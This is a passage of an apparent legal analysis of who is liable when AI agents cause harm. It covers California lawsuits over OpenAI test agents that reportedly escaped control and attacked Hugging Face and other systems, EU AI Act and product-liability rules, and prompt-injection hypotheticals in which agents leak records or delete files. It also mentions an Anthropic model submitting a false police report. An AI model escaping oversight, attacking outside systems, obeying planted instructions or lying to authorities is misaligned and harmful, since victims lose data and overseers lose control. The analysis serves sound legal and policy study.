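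OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it has taken "a series of actions" since the attack. Those actions could help it in court, because a judge will not normally forbid something that is unlikely to happen again. LASST responds by citing other intrusions that came to light after July. Those intrusions cannot show that OpenAI's actions failed, because they happened before OpenAI took them. The agents attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May and entered an Australian health portal in June.

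### What the Attorney General has to prove

Bonta does not have to show a loss, and his main allegations do not depend on anyone having known about Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" systems as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

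The allegation of misleading the public looks the easiest to prove. OpenAI had assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that such statements were likely to deceive, and it can compare them with what happened in July. OpenAI could respond that it described its general practice and never promised that nothing would escape, so the exact wording of its statements will matter a great deal.

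The state's public nuisance claim is more ambitious. Public nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, and in California it requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is only one company, so the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. A judge may hesitate to call a risk of future attacks a present nuisance.

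The state has a helpful precedent. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for homes while knowing it was poisonous. They later settled for $305 million. Merely making the paint would not have been enough to make them liable, which may be why Bonta's office stresses what OpenAI knew.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted one violation for each of a million people who had read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges can set a lower figure for each violation, and the money would go to public funds.

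OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The reply has some merit, since Anthropic found three similar incidents of its own when it looked for them. But the defence is risky, because OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every laboratory has identified, and a practice can still be careless even if it is common.

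If the suit goes ahead, OpenAI may also have to hand over some of the records that Delangue asked for, although a court could keep them confidential. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### The defence that California removed

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California for a further reason. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

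The section does not create new liability. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove carelessness, and one using the computer-crime law must still prove knowledge. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly to blame.

Developers could use the defence of unforeseeability to make much of the forbidden argument anyway. A developer may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected the agent to act as it did, and it could support both arguments with the same evidence. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. The distinction will matter less as more incidents become public, since each makes the next easier to foresee.

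LASST relies on the section, but the wording may not fit its case well. The section concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents harmed Hugging Face. OpenAI might argue that LASST's only harm was the staff time it chose to spend on briefings.

The section would stop both the online shop and the model developer from using one excuse against the shop's customers, but it would not divide the loss between the two companies. Suppose a criminal uses the leaked records to steal $1,000 from a customer, and a jury finds the shop 70% to blame, the developer 20% and the criminal 10%. In California, a victim can generally collect all of a financial loss like this from any negligent defendant. If the shop had gone bankrupt, the customer could claim the full $1,000 from the developer. The developer could then seek the shop's share from the shop, or under some contracts the entire sum, but a bankrupt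 shop would have little money to pay it.

All of this assumes that the developer was negligent, which the customer would have to prove. The evidence would include how the developer trained and tested the model, and the developer would hold most of it.

### One company in both roles

Bot Mutiny reports that LASST argues OpenAI is responsible for the harm because it built the agents and ran them. The case is simpler than most because OpenAI had no customer to blame. It trained the models, chose the tasks, ran the test environment, decided which safeguards to leave out and kept the logs.

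When a deployer builds an agent on another company's model, the developer knows how the model behaved in tests and the deployer knows what the agent can access. Each could truthfully say it didn't know what the other knew, which would make wilful blindness hard to prove against either.

Much of what LASST and California complain about is an operator's conduct: running agents with safeguards off, in a badly isolated environment, without watching them. A deployer can do all of this with a rented or downloaded model. If the plaintiffs win on this ground, a business that tests an agent carelessly and lets it attack a stranger's computers should worry more than the developer that supplied the model.

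An earlier case about a shopping agent supports the same conclusion. Perplexity's Comet logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request and bought things for them. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop, because Amazon was likely to win under the federal computer-crime law and under the same California law that LASST is using. According to FKKS, the court held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the account holder's. Perplexity has appealed. Amazon sued only the company that operated the agent, not the developers of any other models behind it.

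Knowledge was much easier to show in Perplexity's case, because the company had designed Comet to enter those accounts. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. The ruling is therefore more useful to a website that wants to keep agents out than to the victim of an agent that exceeded its instructions. It is also a warning to deployers that an employee's or customer's password does not necessarily give their agent the legal right to use a site.

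Some of California's arguments could still apply to developers as suppliers. The state objects to how OpenAI developed its models as well as how it ran them, and the lead paint companies were liable for paint that other people put on the walls. A state could try the same argument against a developer that promoted a model for unsupervised work while knowing it was dangerous in that role. OpenAI's published warnings and its contract terms on oversight would then count in its favour, at least if its advertising did not contradict them.

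Other plaintiffs are suing developers over the dangers of their models more generally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit from June that includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), their lawyers, who include Whitmer, cite a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI is no longer the only target, but these suits are also against developers and may not settle what a developer and its customer owe each other.

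Anthropic, too, treats liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question and has warned investors that it is one, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Investors may sue over a risk that a company left out, so companies have good reason to list every one they can think of. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose a case. It is still a useful admission, because Anthropic's standard terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

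## European Union law: the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has passed laws with AI in mind, whereas plaintiffs in California have to apply laws on computer crime, nuisance and unfair competition to AI agents. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine those that breach them. Its new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. The online shop in the hypothetical case could not recover its $2 million loss under either law, but both affect what the shop and its model developer could owe others.

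### Who is a provider

The AI Act divides most of its duties between "providers" and "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. Because "deployer" covers only the use of an agent, a business that builds one has a second role.

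Suppose the online shop is in Europe and builds its support agent on a rented model. The model developer is the provider of the model, and the shop is both the provider and the deployer of the agent. The shop counts as a provider because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Under the Act, such a business is a "downstream provider", and the Austrian regulator RTR explains that this is so whether or not the model came from someone else. If the shop had bought a finished agent, the seller would be the provider and the shop only the deployer.

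Becoming the provider of the model itself is much harder. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a model that another company has modified. Under the working rule, the modifier becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 30 million hours of processor time, the shop would have to use more than 10 million, far more than it would need to train a model on a few years of customer emails.

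### What a model developer owes the businesses that build on it

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that want to build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The information for businesses must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and the provider must keep it up to date. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

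The Act does not expressly require developers to tell customers how often prompt injections succeed. The minimum information they must give customers includes the model's intended tasks, its licence and the formats it accepts, while test results belong in the documentation that regulators can request. But a customer could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations requires knowing how often it follows planted instructions. That argument would be strongest when a new model is easier to attack than the one it replaces, as GPT-6 Luna apparently was. Developers may withhold trade secrets, but an average attack success rate would be hard to defend as one, since OpenAI already publishes its own.

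A downstream provider that thinks a developer has broken these rules can complain to the Commission, which set out the procedure in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complainant has to identify itself and give reasons. The online shop could use this channel only if it had built its agent rather than bought it.

Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty is to protect the model and the computers it runs on, for example against theft of the weights, so a developer could meet it in full and still sell access to a model that follows 4% of planted instructions.

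The duty to reduce systemic risks is more relevant, but it concerns large-scale harm. It might cover a weakness that let criminals rob a thousand shops on the same day, but it would not cover the leak at a single shop.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture do not have to supply the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A business that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no right to information from the developer, in addition to having no warranty.

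### High-risk uses and Article 25

The Act's strictest ordinary duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that serve as safety components of certain regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the systems against attack. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it.

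The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, whereas Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two are based on what an agent can read and do. A program that ranks CVs can therefore be high-risk under the Act even if it has no internet access. An agent that answers a shop's emails is not on the Act's high-risk list, even if it can send out 40,000 customer records, and one that reads strangers' emails and moves money may not be either.

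A business can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what an ordinary system is used for. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, if the shop bought a general office assistant and began using it to rank job applicants, the shop would take on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The same happens to a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

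The original seller then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A seller avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale might be enough, and most sellers have good reason to include it.

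A business that builds a high-risk agent on a rented model is in a better position, because it and the model supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is free. It is hard to see how a written agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting the developer. The agreement need not cover who pays for a failure, so the usual liability caps can remain.

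In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) approves of how such rules follow an action along the chain "from provider to deployer to overseer". The approach makes sense for agents because each company controls a different part of the agent. But it depends on companies further up the chain passing on what they know, and Article 25 requires that only for high-risk systems.

### What applies now

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 25.

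| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement by the Commission's AI Office; duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. Lawmakers delayed them, saying that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities. They also added fines for companies that fail to cooperate under Article 25, but these can have no effect until that article applies.

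Systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin are also exempt unless a public authority is to use them or their design later changes significantly. The amendments do not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption will often be short, because developers regularly retire old models. Otherwise, a recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years.

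The duty to identify an AI system already applies to the online shop. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots and other interactive systems must tell users they are not dealing with a human. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, notes that the Commission's guidance names agents as an example. The guidance is not binding, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. A notice would help the shop's customers, but it would not have stopped the leak.

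### Guidance on agents and the first test of enforcement

The Act does not define "AI agent". In May 2026, the law firm ECIJA reported in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) that the European Commission considers agents fully covered, because they normally combine a model with an interface and so count as AI systems. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated as a systemic risk, but describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

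The Commission has been slow to issue more detailed advice. It planned to develop guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies used to describe what inspection bodies are qualified to assess.

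Enforcement has begun with the developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. One concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the other concerned an Anthropic model that had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

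Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is using for research or development before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. However, Singhal notes that the duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks that arise during development. The question matters beyond these two companies, as Soares (2026) describes a similar incident at Google in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems.

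The AI Office may also lack the staff for such work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Since August, the office has been solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models and most agents built by the model's own developer, such as Codex. National authorities supervise agents like the online shop's. If the shop's agent failed because of the model, the shop and the developer could therefore answer to different regulators.

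### When software counts as a defective product

Fines go to public funds, but victims can seek compensation under Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, also titled *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, but a substantially modified product counts as new. If a shop's old support agent could only answer questions and the shop then let it delete files, the new rules might apply from the day of that change.

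A directive works through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same 9 December as the deadline for passing them. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and victims may have a claim against the state.

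The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. The provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer under the directive. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

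Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what other products they will connect to it and whether it can learn. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour, a rule similar to California's bar on the autonomy defence.

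A security weakness can make a product defective, particularly if the product fails to meet a legal cybersecurity requirement relevant to safety. A criminal's exploitation of the weakness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A manufacturer that controls its software is also liable for harm caused by failing to supply a necessary security update. Warnings are not enough to make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that an agent may follow malicious instructions would not protect its maker. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to prompt injection did not by itself make GPT-5.6 Sol defective.

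Victims of a faulty agent will rarely know how it works. If they present a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect was likely. The Product Liability Directive gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

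The presumption about safety rules links the directive to the AI Act. For instance, if a high-risk agent does not keep the logs the Act requires, a court may have to presume it is defective. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, victims will also have to wait for this help.

### A customer's deleted photographs

Suppose the online shop prints photographs and stores its customers' files. This time the hidden instruction in the email causes the agent to delete one customer's family album. The customer has no other copy and pays a specialist €600 to recover the pictures.

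The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The album counts as data, and the €600 counts as the cost of restoring it. If the shop could have restored the album from a backup for free, the customer would probably have had no financial loss to claim. Compensation for distress depends on national law.

The data must not be in professional use. If the customer had also been selling some of the pictures, the claim for those would fail. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. SaaStr and PocketOS could not have claimed under the directive for their deleted databases, because they were companies and the data belonged to their businesses.

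The shop counts as a manufacturer because it developed the agent for its own use. It might object that it sold the customer printing and storage, which are services, and that the directive does not cover services as such. The customer could reply that the defect was in software the shop had put into commercial service. The definitions favour the customer, but courts have yet to apply them to an agent. If the shop had bought a finished agent, the agent's maker would be the manufacturer, and the customer would need another basis for suing the shop.

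It should not be hard to show that the agent was defective, since a stranger's email could make it permanently delete a customer's album without a check or a delay. The shop could easily have prevented the loss with a rule like the 48-hour delay that Railway now applies to deletions.

The customer can also sue the model developer as the maker of a component, a term that includes intangible items connected to a product. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. But the customer must show that the model was defective and that it made the agent defective. The developer would argue that the public cannot expect a model to resist every prompt injection when nobody knows how to build one that does.

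A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence would probably fail for prompt injection, because developers have known about the problem for years and publish how often attacks succeed. The lack of a known cure would not help them, since the defence covers only defects that nobody could have found. Countries may also remove this defence for certain kinds of product.

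The developer has a better defence, which is that the maker of a component is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product into which another company built it. Here the shop let the agent delete albums and let strangers' emails reach the model. The customer's case against the developer would be stronger if the developer had recently made an unannounced update that left the model much more likely to follow planted instructions. A manufacturer is normally not liable for defects that arise after release, but this defence does not cover defects caused by updates under its control.

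### Who pays in the end

If both companies are liable, the customer can collect the full €600 from either one. No contract can limit that claim, so the shop's terms of sale and the developer's liability cap do not affect it. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.

The cap could matter again at this stage. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek recovery from very small and small software suppliers. The shop could argue that this implies large developers cannot get the same protection by contract. The developer could reply that the directive leaves recovery between companies to national law, which usually enforces business contracts. One customer's €600 is far below the shop's $60,000 cap, but if the agent had deleted 5,000 albums at €600 each, the claims would total €3 million. The developer's contract might even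 require the shop to reimburse the developer for whatever it had paid to customers.

### Leaked records and data-protection law

The original leak would fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim, so the shop cannot recover its own $2 million. Its 40,000 customers are natural persons, but a thief who copies their records does not destroy or corrupt the data. The directive does not compensate for loss of privacy or purely financial loss on its own.

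In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped with such claims. It covered claims based on fault, and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the member states and Parliament to agree on it. The shop therefore has to prove its case against the developer under its contract or ordinary national law.

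The customers can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the new directive leaves unchanged. The shop is the "controller" of their data because it decides why and how to use that data. It must protect the data appropriately, normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and warn the customers if the risk to them is high. The regulator can fine the shop for poor security, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

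Customers can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the rules entitles them to compensation only if it caused damage, but that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that the company must prove its security was appropriate, and that a hacker's involvement does not automatically excuse it. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be suitable compensation for losing control of personal data in a leak at Facebook. If all 40,000 of the shop's customers received that much, the total would be €4 million, though many would probably never claim.

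The model developer is usually a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf. It is liable only if it breaks the GDPR's rules for processors or goes against the controller's lawful instructions. A customer could argue that the developer went against those instructions when its model followed an attacker's email. But that argument would be difficult to win, because the shop's own harness looked up the records and sent them out.

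The GDPR also treats the accidental or unlawful destruction of personal data as a breach, so the customer who lost the family album could have a claim against the shop even if the shop had bought its agent from someone else.

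## Proposals for dividing responsibility

European law and the developers' contracts mainly determine who pays after an agent has failed. They are less useful to companies that want to agree beforehand on who should prevent which failures. Industry groups, government agencies and academics have proposed ways to divide the work of prevention, and some also discuss who should pay. The industry proposals mostly adapt an arrangement that businesses already use with cloud providers.

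### The cloud model and its limits

A business that keeps its files on Amazon's cloud divides the security work with Amazon under the "shared responsibility model". Amazon protects the buildings, maintains the machines and stops one customer from reaching another's data. The customer decides who may open its files, protects its passwords and updates the software it installs. If the customer rents a finished application instead of bare machines, the provider does more of the work.

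In 2019 an intruder copied data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank that used Amazon's cloud. The bank had misconfigured a firewall and given it access to more files than it needed. Under the shared responsibility model, configuring the firewall and limiting its access were both the bank's job, and in 2020 its regulator fined it $80 million. Amazon had done its part, but it could still make the same mistake less dangerous for every customer, and in November 2019 it released a safer version of the service from which the intruder had obtained login credentials.

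This division of responsibility works because each side's part behaves predictably. If a customer marks a folder as private and Amazon's software still lets strangers in, an engineer can find the fault and tell whose it is. The same is true of an agent's passwords, permissions and servers, but not of its language model. Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. The developer cannot test a model with every customer's tools and data, and the customer cannot inspect how the model was trained.

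Prompt injection also involves both sides, because a malicious email is part of the customer's data but works by changing what the developer's model does. Each side can truthfully blame the other, since the customer let strangers' text reach sensitive records and the model followed the instructions in it.

### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes how, after a failure, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the team that built the application blames the model. The coalition, an industry project, published its remedy, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), on 26 May 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component.

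1. Business and usage covers industry regulations, staff training and rules on acceptable use.
2. Information covers the data the system uses and who may see it.
3. Application covers the product built around the model, including its tools.
4. Platform covers the services and computers that run the model.
5. Model provider covers the trained model and its training data.

Earlier versions of the cloud model for AI, such as Microsoft's, had three layers: usage, application and platform. The coalition added data owners and model suppliers, and put regulation into the usage layer. It also distinguishes accountability, which means answering for a result, from responsibility, which means doing the work. For example, several companies can work on an application's safety systems, but the application's developer is accountable for them.

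The coalition illustrates the scheme with a prompt injection that gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal information from a connected database. Four parties have to answer for different things:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections such as keeping customers' systems apart, which limit the damage.
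- The application developer answers for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The business using the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a plan for incidents.

The online shop in the hypothetical case would fill the last two roles, since it built its own agent. This division of roles is a sensible way to organise repairs, because on the day of the leak the shop would know that it had to restrict the lookup tool itself and ask the developer about the model. The coalition also lists the evidence a customer should request from each supplier. For example, a customer should ask a model provider for the results of simulated attacks and an agent platform for instructions on overriding the agent.

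The scheme is less clear about the model. It makes the provider responsible for the model's susceptibility to attack, but the coalition sets no maximum attack success rate. A developer whose model follows 4% of planted instructions could publish that figure and argue that it had met its responsibility.

The rule of one accountable party also does not hold where injection is most likely. The coalition's table of responsibility for each part of a prompt assigns the user's input to the customer and the built-in safety instructions to the model provider. Responsibility for documents that the agent retrieves falls to the application developer if the customer bought a finished product, and to the customer if it runs everything itself. On a rented platform, the coalition marks this responsibility as "shared". The EchoLeak email reached Copilot as retrieved text, and many businesses that build their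 own agents use a rented platform.

The coalition also divides accountability by how independently an agent acts, using six levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. At the lowest two, a person starts every action, so the user or the user's organisation is accountable. At the middle two, a person approves plans or watches the agent work, and the application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour. At the top two, the agent acts largely alone, and the application developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform. Blaming people less for actions they did not choose is reasonable, but a business could then shift blame to its suppliers by supervising its agent less. The coalition limits this by keeping the business accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and for being able to stop it.

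The shop could not use the framework to determine who pays for its $2 million loss, because the Coalition for Secure AI leaves liability to law and contracts. The coalition advises customers to negotiate contracts that match the division of work and, for the most autonomous agents, to require clauses that hold the platform supplier accountable for outcomes. The standard terms instead make customers responsible for what their agents do.

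Employees of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon and Anthropic helped write and review the framework. They brought practical knowledge, but small deployers and third parties harmed by agents had no obvious representative. Still, the framework does not always favour suppliers. It gives companies that supply agent frameworks primary responsibility for safety controls around running tools, which fits poorly with Anthropic's position in the Model Context Protocol dispute. Anthropic could cite another table, which makes the application developer responsible for connections to tools.

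### What governments and other bodies advise

The Frontier Model Forum proposes that each party secure the layers it can change. Model developers should anticipate how customers are likely to use their models, help others build safeguards and keep working on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory. Deployers should isolate the agent, limit its access, check its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. The Forum also includes the websites and merchants that agents deal with, which most schemes leave out. They may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.

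The Forum's brief defines tool suppliers but assigns them no duties. That is a serious gap after the postmark-mcp case, in which the tool's publisher committed the theft. The brief makes deployers responsible for most of the controls that work regardless of what the model does. This is technically sound, because those controls have to sit outside the model, but it is also convenient for the Forum's members, which are large developers.

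Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users understand their own responsibilities. Making people accountable includes deciding where a person must approve an action. The framework is aimed mainly at organisations that deploy agents, so it is more useful for organising a business internally than for settling a dispute with a model developer.

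The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, divides work by task. Its *Appendix A* assigns procurement to people with the financial, legal or policy authority to buy models from outside suppliers, and governance to people with legal authority in the organisation that designs, develops or deploys the system. A developer and its customer would both have people in the governance group, and the appendix does not specify which of them is responsible.

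| Guidance | Who wrote it | Who gets most of the work | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Industry coalition | One party for each component, in principle | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large model developers | Whoever controls the layer | No |
| Singapore's framework | Government agency | The organisation deploying the agent | No |
| NIST's framework | US government agency | Whoever performs the task | No |
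| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries | Mainly the organisation adopting the agent | No |

None of this guidance binds a company unless a law or contract refers to it. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may still consider what respected bodies advised. A deployer that ignored repeated advice to limit its agent's access would have trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. The advice is much less specific about how a developer should train a model, so a judge has less to compare a developer's conduct with.

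### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published in June by MIT's FutureTech group, examines where specialists place responsibility. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited, 214 completed the three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and rated seven groups, from developers to members of the public, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

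Experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Users and affected members of the public mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. Deployers came in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

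Of the participants, 103 claimed expertise in one of the risks, security weaknesses in AI systems. One expert strongly disagreed with what they described as the prevailing view, that model developers are primarily responsible. The expert argued that the weakness is in the whole system and not the model, that "no system is expected to secure itself", and that a developer selling its model as a service is responsible as a deployer. Another expert wrote that only safeguards outside the model could reduce the danger, and that those would sometimes fail too.

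The ratings are a weak guide to who should pay. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of the obligation to lead, the ability to act, and the extent to which a party causes the harm. An expert could therefore give developers a 5 because they are the most able to help, without thinking that they should compensate the online shop. The security category also included flaws in hardware and programming tools, and much of the survey concerned disasters with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It is reasonable to want developers to prevent such disasters, since a deployer's safeguards would be too small or too late, but this argument is weaker for a leak at one shop.

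Of the panelists who gave an employer type, about 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it did not influence the results. The researchers also think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not resolve.

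### The case for deployers

Those who would put most of the responsibility on deployers argue that deployers decide what an agent can access. One shop may use a model to answer questions about opening hours, while another gives the same model access to 40,000 customer records. The developer charges both shops the same price per token and may not know how either uses the model. Only the second shop can decide that its agent does not need all those records.

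A participant in the Delphi study with experience on the deployer's side argued that responsibility for privacy should follow control over exposure. The participant reasoned that the deployer chooses the suppliers, decides what data to collect and how long to keep it, controls access and trains the staff, and that it is the only company with a direct relationship to the people whose data is at stake.

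This position also has practical advantages. Victims would know whom to approach, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada. A deployer that expected to pay for damage would restrict its agent now, using ordinary software that already works, instead of waiting for a model that resists every prompt injection. Deployers unable to bear the risk would buy less powerful agents, which may be the right result.

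The argument is weakest where the deployer has no real choice. Microsoft's customers could not have repaired Copilot, and a business that pins a model version can still be affected by faults in the developer's servers. A small business also cannot run the thousands of test attacks needed to detect that a new model is slightly more vulnerable. If it bore every loss, some of those losses would come from risks it could not detect or reduce.

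### The case for developers

Only the developer can retrain a rented model, and each improvement reaches every customer. If better training costs $5 million and the developer has 10,000 business customers, the cost is $500 per customer, less than most of them would pay an engineer for a day or two.

The developer may also be the first to notice that separate attacks are connected. A single shop would see a strange email as an isolated event, but a developer that receives reports from a hundred shops can recognise a campaign, train its model to resist it and warn its other customers. The developer's view is incomplete, because some customers do not let it keep their data and it may not see what their tools did, but it still sees more than any one customer does.

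Saeri and colleagues compare this position to product liability, which puts responsibility on those closest to the design. They add that competition discourages caution, since a developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Making developers pay for harm would give them more reason to be cautious. Developers are also more likely than a small business to have the money to compensate victims.

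But if developers paid for everything, deployers would have less reason to limit what their agents can do. The online shop could give its agent access to every record, save money by not limiting lookups, and leave the developer to pay for the leak. The developer would then have to raise prices, refuse risky customers or supervise how thousands of businesses set up their agents. Some supervision might be useful, but it would give developers a lot of power over their customers.

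### What economics adds

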